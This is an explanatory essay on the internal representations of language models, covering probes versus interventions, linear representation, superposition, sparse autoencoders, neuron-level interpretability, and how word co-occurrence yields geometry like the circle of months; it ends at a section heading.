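# How language models represent knowledge internally, and what next-token prediction may miss

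## What is a latent space, and what does it mean to find knowledge in one?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. In between, the model works only with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The space of all vectors that could occur at a given stage of the computation is called a latent space. Inputs with similar meanings tend to have vectors that are close together in this space.

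Researchers can recover a surprising amount of information from these vectors, such as the tense of a sentence or the year a person was born, but they disagree about what this shows. On a deflationary view, a language model only matches statistics about which words follow which, at enormous scale. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the structures researchers keep finding inside the models make that view hard to hold. A system that learns mainly by predicting text may also miss much that people know but seldom write down, and perhaps some things that nobody could write down.

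### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer starts by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "The capital of France is" would typically become five tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a large table. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The embedding does not depend on context, so "France" starts out with the same numbers in a travel guide as in a football report.

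Word vectors are older than transformers. The word2vec software of 2013 gave each word a single vector, so "club" had the same numbers in "golf club" and "club sandwich". A transformer also starts with a single vector for each word, but then changes it based on the other words.

It does so in layers, often several dozen of them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. No layer replaces this vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in:

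new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At the position of "is", a head scores every position up to and including this one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds in a weighted mix of information from those positions. The position of "is" can therefore pick up information about France. The essay *logit prisms* traced this step in the small model Gemma-2b on nearly the same sentence, and found that the "France" token strongly affects the output through one particular head in layer 15.

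The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (originally one that sets negative values to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLPs often retrieve facts.

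After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so a token whose logit is higher by one gets about 2.7 times the probability. As *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, the next token comes only from the vector at the final position, which attention has exposed to everything before it. If the model has worked well, "Paris" has one of the highest probabilities.

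The layers between the embedding and the unembedding matter. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer without any. The best it can learn is which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". To complete "The capital of France is", it would have to guess from the word "is" alone. Yu (2023) follows the same sentence through a model and notes that the probability of "Paris" is still small at the first layer's input.

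The values of a vector for one particular input are its activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights (the numbers in the model's tables and matrices) stay fixed once training ends. Whatever links France to Paris must therefore be in the weights, and the activations show the model using it. A single number in the residual stream need not mean anything on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Every coordinate would change, but the angles and distances between vectors would not. This is one reason researchers look for meaning in directions rather than in individual coordinates.

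### What the training rewards

The weights start out random. Training consists of showing the model a great deal of text, comparing its predictions with the token that actually came next, and adjusting all the weights slightly to do better. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction it is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.9 it is 0.11, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6, so the penalty for confident mistakes is steep. Training lowers the average of this number over trillions of tokens.

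The "correct" token here is whichever one comes next in the document. If the document reads "The capital of France is a wonderful place in spring", the correct token after "is" is "a", and a model that confidently predicted "Paris" would incur a high loss. The loss therefore rewards truth only to the extent that truth helps the model predict what people wrote.

Next-token prediction is the objective only of pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions with good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for getting something right, such as a mathematics problem. Many current models also take in images or sound. Eric Drexler's 2025 essay *LLMs and Beyond* argues that such systems are no longer "language models". It also objects to calling them next-token predictors, because that confuses a training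 objective with what the trained system does. Beckmann and Queloz agree that the objective reveals little about *how* a model meets it. Post-training also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a structure found inside a finished chat model may not have come from pretraining on text.

### Comparing, reading and changing vectors

The usual way to compare two vectors is by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

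cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Intuition from two or three dimensions misleads here. In 4,096 dimensions the similarities between randomly chosen directions cluster around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.05 is already three standard deviations from chance, even though the two vectors are within three degrees of perpendicular. (Real activations do not spread evenly over all directions, so this is only a rough baseline.)

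Researchers train a probe to find out whether activations carry a particular piece of information. They run many sentences through the model, save the vector h from a chosen layer for each one, label each sentence with the property they are looking for, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the vector. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where w is a list of weights that defines a direction in latent space and b is a constant. If the probe predicts the labels of new sentences accurately, the property is decodable from that layer.

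Part of that success can come from the probe itself, since a flexible enough probe can learn almost anything. As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels and measuring how much better the probe performs with the real ones.

An intervention goes further and changes the activation while the model is running. One can remove a direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along w, replace that part with the one from a different input, or add more of it. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting activations into many separate directions) to find a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form,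 the answer began "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the direction can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about what the direction does in normal use, because ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range.

### Why decodable does not mean used

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy demonstrated this problem in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using almost 70,000 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Yet when they probed the trained networks on new sentences in both tenses, the probes identified the tense 78 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes did about as well on networks trained on an equally large set of pairs with mixed tenses.

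The information about tense came mostly from the word vectors that the networks started with, which other researchers had trained earlier on other text. In a follow-up on the full data, Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, and accuracy on tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. Nothing in the task had removed the tense information that the original vectors carried. The control is imperfect because a parser picked out the past-tense sentences, and its labels matched the benchmark's only 89% of the time, so it probably included some present-tense sentences. These networks also predate the widespread use of transformers.

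The difficulty persists in the newer architecture, in a subtler form. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "(name) was born in 19" and trained probes to predict the person's birth year from the activations. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the years very closely. Emneby and colleagues then replaced the component along the probe's direction for one person, say someone born in the 1920s, with the same component from someone born in the 1980s. If the model used that direction, its guess should have moved towards the 1980s. It hardly moved, and the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the years less well, but swapping along its direction cut the error to 7.1.

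So the model does use information about birth year, and the better-fitting probe had found the wrong direction. This happened because least squares weights each of the main directions in the data by its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. Where the activations barely vary, the divisor is close to zero, so even an accidental correlation gets an enormous weight. Some of the close fit was surely noise, because Emneby and colleagues scored the probe on the same prompts they had trained it on. But they saw the same failure in a toy transformer whose data contained every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, so sampling noise can't explain it there.

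A probe often picks up a mixture of information the model uses and information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe for truthfulness in the model Gemma-2-9B into components. Removing components that both the probe and the model's answer depended on flipped between 13 and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing components that mattered mainly to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random components flipped 1%.

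The reverse mismatch also occurs in image models that count objects, where *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports middle-layer activations that affect the answer even though a probe can barely read the count from them. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that information is absent. A failed intervention is also inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the model may hold the same information in a second place and behave as before.

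Finding knowledge in a latent space can mean several things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four questions that people tend to confuse: whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is relevant to the system's goals, whether it is in a format the rest of the system could use, and whether the system does use it. For example, an experimenter might decode the texture of a maze's walls from the brain activity of a rat looking for food, even if the texture makes no difference to where the rat goes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a real representation must also be capable of being wrong, so that it can explain the system's failures as well as its successes, but the paper drops that condition. Most experiments on language models can use a weaker standard, which requires that a probe can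 read the property and that changing what the probe reads changes the model's behaviour as predicted.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Even a finding that meets this standard may concern only one kind of knowledge. The simplest kind is knowing *that* something is so, for example that Paris is the capital of France. Text states such facts explicitly, and the next token often depends on them. Most probing work has been on this kind of knowledge, partly because the answers are easy to label right or wrong.

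Knowing *how* to do something seems different from knowing facts, though some philosophers think it is a kind of factual knowledge. Someone can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how, and someone who can recite the explanation may still be unable to ride. A model can demonstrate skills that consist of handling text, such as translating or writing a program, by using them. But a correct description of how to ride a bicycle doesn't settle whether the model knows how to ride one.

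Another kind of knowledge is knowing what an experience is like, such as smelling coffee or having a toothache. A probe might well separate sentences about toothaches from sentences about headaches, and an intervention might change the model's output from one complaint to the other. Both results would show that the model tracks how people talk about pain. It is much harder to say whether there could be anything more to find, and what test would find it.

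The last kind of knowledge is judging what is good or right, though philosophers dispute whether such judgements are knowledge at all. A person can know that most of their neighbours condemn breaking a promise without judging it wrong themselves. This difference between reporting a moral view and holding one is clear enough in people, but a direction in latent space that separates "wrong" from "fine" could reflect either.

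## What form does a concept take inside a model?

The probes for birth year and truthfulness rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a property such as "true" corresponds to a direction in latent space. Much of the research on the insides of language models depends on this hypothesis, but in 2026 researchers were still debating how far it holds, what exactly it means and whether they need it.

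### From word analogies to a definition

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that adding and subtracting word vectors could capture relations between words. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word vector, leaving out those three words, is "queen". This works when the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so that one vector can stand for the change from male to female. Similar steps linked countries to their capitals and verbs to their past tenses. Leaving out the input words, as the usual test did, made the results look a little better, because the nearest vector is otherwise often "king" itself.

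Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch later turned the observation into a definition for language models, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) restates. Let h be the vector at the final position after the last layer, and let u(y) be the unembedding's list of numbers for token y. The probability of y is proportional to e raised to the power h · u(y). Given pairs of words that differ only in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress", "the direction for female" could mean several things.

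It could be a difference between embeddings. The concept has a direction d if

u(queen) − u(king) = α d

for some positive number α, and the same d works for every other pair, though α may vary.

It could also be what a probe reads. Dividing the two probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

ln [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king)) = α (h · d)

so h · d indicates whether the model leans towards the female word. This follows from the softmax, and it means that anyone who has found d as a difference already has a linear probe.

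A concept could also be what an intervention changes. The intervention adds a vector v to h to make the female word more likely, without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the text is in English or French. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Adding αv, with α positive, shifts the log ratio above by α (v · d), so v · d must be positive. If d′ is the direction for French, v · d′ must be zero. These conditions don't require v to be parallel to d. If d · d′ is positive, adding a multiple of d also makes the output more French, so v must be tilted away from d′ relative to d, until v · d′ is zero.

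Park and colleagues link the probe to the intervention with what they call a causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors, which count as perpendicular when the result is zero. The ordinary one is a · b, and theirs is aᵀMb, with the matrix M chosen so that the directions of separable concepts are perpendicular. The same M converts every probe direction d into an intervention direction v = Md, which meets both conditions because v · d′ is the product that M sets to zero. Park and colleagues estimated M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

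The need for such a matrix is easy to miss because a program stores both probes and interventions as lists of 4,096 numbers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the two behave differently when the coordinates change. Suppose a space has two dimensions and the probe and the intervention are both (1, 1). If you stretch the first axis tenfold, the intervention becomes (10, 1), but the probe has to become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine between them drops from 1 to about 0.2, although only the units on one axis have changed. This is one possible reason why the birth-year probe of Emneby and colleagues worked badly for steering even though it read birth years well.

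The definition requires separable concepts to stay exactly unchanged in every context, which a real model can satisfy only approximately. The derivation also works only at the last layer, directly before the unembedding. In earlier layers, attention and MLPs still have to process the vector, so researchers have to test by experiment whether concepts behave linearly there.

### More directions than dimensions

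A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. A model that can discuss chess openings and tax law presumably needs more concepts than that. But the space can hold far more directions if they only have to be nearly perpendicular.

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.016 (1/64), and much larger values are very rare. In d dimensions, the chance that the absolute value exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). A set of N random directions contains fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds ε is less than N² e^(−dε²/2). If this bound is at most 1, some set of N directions must have no pair that exceeds ε, so N can be as large as e^(dε²/4). For d = 4,096, this guarantees about 28,000 directions with cosines of up to 0.1, or about 10 billion with cosines of up to 0.15, which still keeps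 every pair within nine degrees of perpendicular.

Superposition is the idea that models exploit this room. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, write it as

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₖcₖ

where the c's are concept directions of length 1 drawn from a very large stock, the a's are positive strengths, and only a few concepts are present at once. In their example, "Paris" might be a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with no contribution from "baseball".

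This scheme is limited by how many concepts are active at once. Reading a concept by taking the dot product of h with its direction also picks up a little of every other active concept. If k random directions are active at strength 1, these errors add up to about √k/64. The total is about 0.1 with 40 active concepts, which a model can tolerate, but about 1 with 4,000, which is as large as the signal. So the number of directions that fit is by itself a poor guide to how many concepts a model can use.

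Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. When each input feature was rarely active, a network with two dimensions could store five features, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. When the features were often active together, it stored only the two most important ones.

Evidence from full-sized models was less direct and came largely from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. (A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers inside an MLP.) But the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if the directions for two concepts are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both concepts. There are still no more concepts than dimensions, and rotating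 the axes by 45 degrees would separate the concepts perfectly.

### Learning a dictionary of directions

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large stock, it should be possible to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with a small separate network:

f = ReLU(W₁(h − b) + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b

The first line turns the activation h into a much longer list f, often with tens of thousands of entries or more. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most entries can be exactly zero. The second line rebuilds the activation as a sum of the columns of W₂, each weighted by its entry in f. Those columns are the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and both constant vectors to lower

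loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers keep the columns of W₂ at length 1 because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty without using fewer entries, by making the columns longer and the entries smaller. The penalty also shrinks entries that should be large, so some later versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries and set the rest to zero.

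These dictionaries have produced many directions that people can interpret, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But a good score on this loss shows only that sparse sums can approximate the activations. Yao and colleagues note that the reconstruction term alone can't identify the dictionary, because one can mix the columns of W₂ and unmix the entries of f to match without changing ĥ. The penalty on f removes most of this freedom, so the resulting directions depend partly on the researcher's assumption that sparse descriptions are the right ones, and on the dictionary size they chose.

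The approximation can also be worse than it looks. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated how much a model's next-token prediction worsens when its activations at a single layer are replaced with the best reconstructions then available. Prediction usually fell to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He extrapolated from known scaling curves, and sparse autoencoders have changed since, but a seemingly small rise in loss can still mean that many rare features are missing, because each matters for only a few tokens.

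The tools may also find structure in anything, including networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A neatly labelled dictionary entry is therefore weak evidence until someone has compared it with what the same procedure finds in an untrained network.

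### Circles

Some concepts have a shape that a single direction can't capture. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and the months likewise, apparently because of patterns in how people write about them. If each day is a seventh of a turn after the one before, "two days after Saturday" means rotating by two sevenths of a turn, which lands on Monday. On a straight line, Saturday and Monday would be near opposite ends. Engels and colleagues also changed the position on the circle while models were doing this kind of calendar arithmetic, and the answers changed accordingly. The circle therefore passes the stricter test of being used by the models, as well as the test of being decodable.

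Mackey and colleagues propose a general way to tell straight parts of a representation from curved ones. When a concept is a ray from the origin, strengthening it slightly moves the vector along that ray. On a circle centered on the origin, a small step is at right angles to the vector. Projecting an activation onto the directions in which it can move locally therefore keeps the rays and removes the circles.

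They tried this on a small network that had to add numbers modulo 53 (clock arithmetic with 53 hours) and also reproduce a short list of mostly zero inputs. The network did the addition with two circles. Keeping only the straight part reduced addition to chance but preserved the second task almost perfectly. When they kept only the remainder, addition survived and the second task was ruined. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same network. Of its 28 dictionary entries, 22 each covered a different part of the surface formed by the two circles, so a researcher who looked only at the dictionary would have seen 22 separate features instead of two circles.

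In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, Mackey and colleagues found that most of the interpretable content was in the straight part, except on tasks with a known curved geometry. They measured this content with the J-lens, a tool from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The J-lens estimates how a vector at one layer affects the last layer on average, then passes the result through the unembedding to get a list of words. Because the J-lens is a linear map, it may detect straight structure better than curved structure. The clean separation in the small network was also partly due to its near-perfect circles and a space with enough dimensions for all of them.

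### Hierarchies and regions

Concepts are also related to each other. Every sparrow is a bird and every bird is an animal, but a list of directions doesn't obviously contain this information. Xiong adds it by giving each attribute a threshold as well as a direction, so that "can fly" picks out everything on one side of a flat boundary in latent space. A concept is the region where several of these half-spaces overlap, so "bird" might be the overlap of "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs". Adding an attribute shrinks the region, and the smaller region is a subconcept. Mathematicians call this structure a lattice, because any two concepts have a most specific concept that contains them both and a most general concept that they both contain.

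To test this, Xiong took words for animals, plants, foods, events and cognition from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and had GPT-4o label each with attributes. He then fitted a direction and threshold for each attribute in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For animals, the fitted boundaries recovered the labels with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 82 to 83%, against about 45% for random directions. For events, the scores were 70 to 72%. Inferring which concepts include others was harder. The best score was 77%, for animals in Llama-3.1-8B. For plants in Mistral-7B, the method did worse than comparing average vectors.

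Xiong's proof shows that any table of objects and attributes generates a lattice once thresholds determine which objects have which attributes, so the existence of a lattice is not a finding about language models. The empirical question is how well the boundaries match human labels. Xiong did not intervene on the regions, so the evidence here is only of decodability. Some outputs are also odd. The concept below "dog" and "wolf" should cover whatever is both a dog and a wolf, but its list of top words began "dog, hound, puppy, terrier". The concept above them was more sensible, with "predator", "animal" and "canine" among its top words.

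*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) defines a concept as a region rather than a direction. A basic region is the set of all final vectors for which a given token, say "dog", gets the highest logit. A category such as "pet" is a union of these regions. The unembedding guarantees that the basic regions have flat sides and fill the whole space without overlapping. An unembedding full of random numbers would guarantee the same, so the regions are informative only when their sizes or positions match something about meaning.

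In a follow-up to the original definition, Park and colleagues reported that categories form polytopes (many-dimensional shapes with flat faces) and that levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular to each other. But according to Ma and Wolfinger, Golechha and colleagues found the same patterns in random, meaningless sets of concepts. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular.

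### One hypothesis or several

Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in when they count two representations as the same. Under one version, a latent space might count as unchanged after any reversible stretching, shearing and shifting. These changes preserve lines, planes and the equality of equal steps, but angles and lengths lose their meaning. If only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling are allowed, angles keep their meaning, and if scaling is ruled out as well, so do lengths. The claim that the weekdays lie in a plane holds under all of these changes, while the claim that two concepts are perpendicular holds only under changes that preserve angles.

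The choice of how to measure angles isn't entirely free, because the network's design allows some changes to its vectors that don't affect its output. Inside an attention head, the score is the dot product of a query vector from one position and a key vector from another. In the basic design, one can transform all the queries with any invertible matrix and transform the keys to compensate, and the model will behave identically. The angle between two queries therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of how to write the weights. Transforming the queries and keys this way doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

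A single study can also use more than one member of the family. Yao and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues on a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. In one intervention, Arditi and colleagues added the vector to activations at its full length, so its length mattered. In another, they removed the component of the activations along the vector's line, so only the line mattered. Both interventions worked, but they are evidence about slightly different things, even though both are described as being about "the refusal direction".

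Some of the apparent disagreements are therefore about words. Nobody in this argument denies that weekdays form a circle, but the circle refutes the hypothesis only if "linear" means a single direction. Yao and colleagues also allow planes, so they see no conflict. Mackey and colleagues add the curved parts to the sum of directions and call the result the weak linear representation hypothesis. Defining a concept as a direction or as a region is also largely a choice, at least at the last layer, where both descriptions come from the same unembedding matrix. Other questions are empirical, such as whether a model's hierarchies are more orderly than random ones and whether changing a position on a circle changes the model's answer.

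### Back to single neurons

Researchers developed most of this geometric account because they had given up on reading neurons directly. In the autumn of 2026, several groups argued that they had given up too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition, some of which he helped produce. InceptionV1, an older image model, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

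He thinks most neurons that still look mixed developed new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and many neurons do different things at each. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He says these figures are preliminary and depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing.

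The Goodfire companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic but covers only one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs raised the loss by 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a judge model given only a neuron's description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

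Shortly afterwards, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which is multiplied by the neuron's activation and added to the residual stream. A negative activation reverses the vector's direction. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to translate these vectors into words, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

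Researchers have addressed three standard objections to studying neurons. The first is that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs. They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The second is that the model's internal code changes from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers can't be compared. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The third is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed this, as they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so one could still work out how the model recalled it.

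A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how the new measure differs from the old one. It fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, although its inputs look like a strange mixture. An automated description of when the neuron fires, the kind earlier studies relied on, didn't mention the name.

The 1% figure is compatible with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because it measures something different. It also depends on treating "John" as one concept. Someone who counts the program and the evangelist separately would call this neuron mixed, though counting them together is natural when outputs are read as words. The practical results don't depend on this choice. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that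 neurons' output vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Neurons picked by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The first reply to Goodfire concerned scale. For *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a blogger writing as inneratom-ai measured what share of their neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token was about twenty times as high because larger models have many more neurons. Even the largest Gemma 3 model needed a much bigger share than the 7.8% in Tigges and colleagues' model. These results don't test whether each neuron has a clear meaning, but they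 suggest that explaining a single prediction through its neurons requires a longer explanation as models grow, even if every neuron is readable.

The number of concepts that share a neuron depends partly on how one counts concepts. When Cammarata trained smaller versions of his image model, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, and in larger versions separate neurons took over particular kinds. One can describe the small model's neuron as representing one broad concept or many narrow ones. However one counts, superposition also predicts that later parts of a network should recover a concept from a combination of neurons unrelated to it. The classic example was an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across dog neurons. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that nothing in the network uses the combination, and that he knows of no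 other published circuit with the structure superposition predicts.

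## Why does predicting the next token produce this geometry?

Training a language model lowers its cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the next token. Nobody programs in a circle of months or a hierarchy, so any such structure must come from patterns in the text, the network's design or the way training searches for good weights. Researchers have worked out two explanations in detail. One starts from how often pairs of words appear near each other, and the other from what a reader has to keep track of to predict well.

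### From word counts to coordinates

The word-pair explanation is exact only for word embeddings such as word2vec's. These also come from a prediction task, guessing which words appear near a given word, but each word has a single vector whatever the context. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, compare how often two words meet in text with how often they would meet by chance. Let P_ij be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let P_i and P_j be the overall frequencies of the two words. The normalised co-occurrence is

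M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

M_ij is 0 when two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, −2 when they never appear together, and close to 2 when they appear together far more often than chance predicts. When they appear together twice as often as chance predicts, it is 0.67, which is close to the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69). M_ij generally stays close to ln(P_ij / (P_i P_j)) unless the ratio is extreme.

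The values for all pairs form a large table, the matrix M. In 2025 Karkada and other colleagues had shown that word2vec's training approximately looks for vectors whose dot products match this table, so that w_i · w_j ≈ M_ij. The best match comes from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector φ is a list of numbers, one per word, that M merely rescales when it multiplies the list, and the scaling factor λ is the eigenvalue. With d dimensions available, the best vectors use the eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues:

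w_i = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i))

The leading eigenvectors therefore determine how the words are arranged. Finding them usually requires a computer, but we can work them out by hand for the months of the year.

### The twelve months

Suppose that M depends only on how far apart two months are, so that January and February meet as often, relative to chance, as November and December. Write C(s) for the value at a distance of s months, number the months m = 0 to 11, and try a wave that completes n cycles a year, cos(2πnm/12). Multiplying this list by M gives, for month m,

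Σ C(s) cos(2πn(m + s)/12) = (Σ C(s) cos(2πns/12)) × cos(2πnm/12)

where both sums run over s = 0 to 11. The step from left to right uses the formula for the cosine of a sum. Its sine terms cancel because three months later counts exactly as much as three months earlier. The wave comes back unchanged apart from the factor in brackets, so it is an eigenvector and that factor is its eigenvalue. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. The months therefore get their coordinates in pairs:

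(aₙ cos(2πnm/12), aₙ sin(2πnm/12))

For n = 1, these are points on a circle, with consecutive months 30 degrees apart. For n = 2, consecutive months are 60 degrees apart, so the months go around the circle twice and January and July are at the same point.

The amplitudes aₙ depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance. On Wikipedia Karkada and colleagues found a roughly exponential decline, e^(−distance/σ), where σ is the width of the decline and they measure distance in half-years. In the limit of many words spread evenly around the year, and leaving out a factor common to all the amplitudes,

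aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

With a width of 1, a₁ is about 0.43 and a₂ about 0.22. Variance is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the first circle accounts for nearly four times as much variance as the second. A plot of the two main dimensions therefore shows a plain circle. A third dimension adds part of the faster wave, which bends the circle into the shape of a Pringle.

Real counts fit this well. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeats the analysis on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia and reports median steps of 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 on the second. Because "May" is also a verb, Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the main dimensions of their word embeddings.

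Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives them an open curve made of waves. Karkada and colleagues found small kinks in the curve at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years don't fit the pattern of the rest. The waves also explain why linear probes work on dates and places. A probe can approximate a straight line by adding up waves of different frequencies, as in a Fourier series, and more waves give a better approximation. So although the years lie on a curve, a linear probe can find a direction along which later years lie further out.

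### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

The months can form a circle even without data from sentences that mention two of them. Karkada and colleagues describe a test that removes every such sentence, though in practice they edited the table of counts, setting the entry for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the deleted co-occurrences. In the idealised theory, vectors with unlimited dimensions would reproduce the zeros, and the circle would disappear.

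The missing information came from other words. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Every seasonal word adds to the eigenvalue of the yearly wave, whereas the edit changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. Ten well-chosen seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The circle thus reflects more than how people list months. The time of year is a hidden variable that influences many words, and each month's vector encodes its place in the year.

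### Chords, stars and family trees

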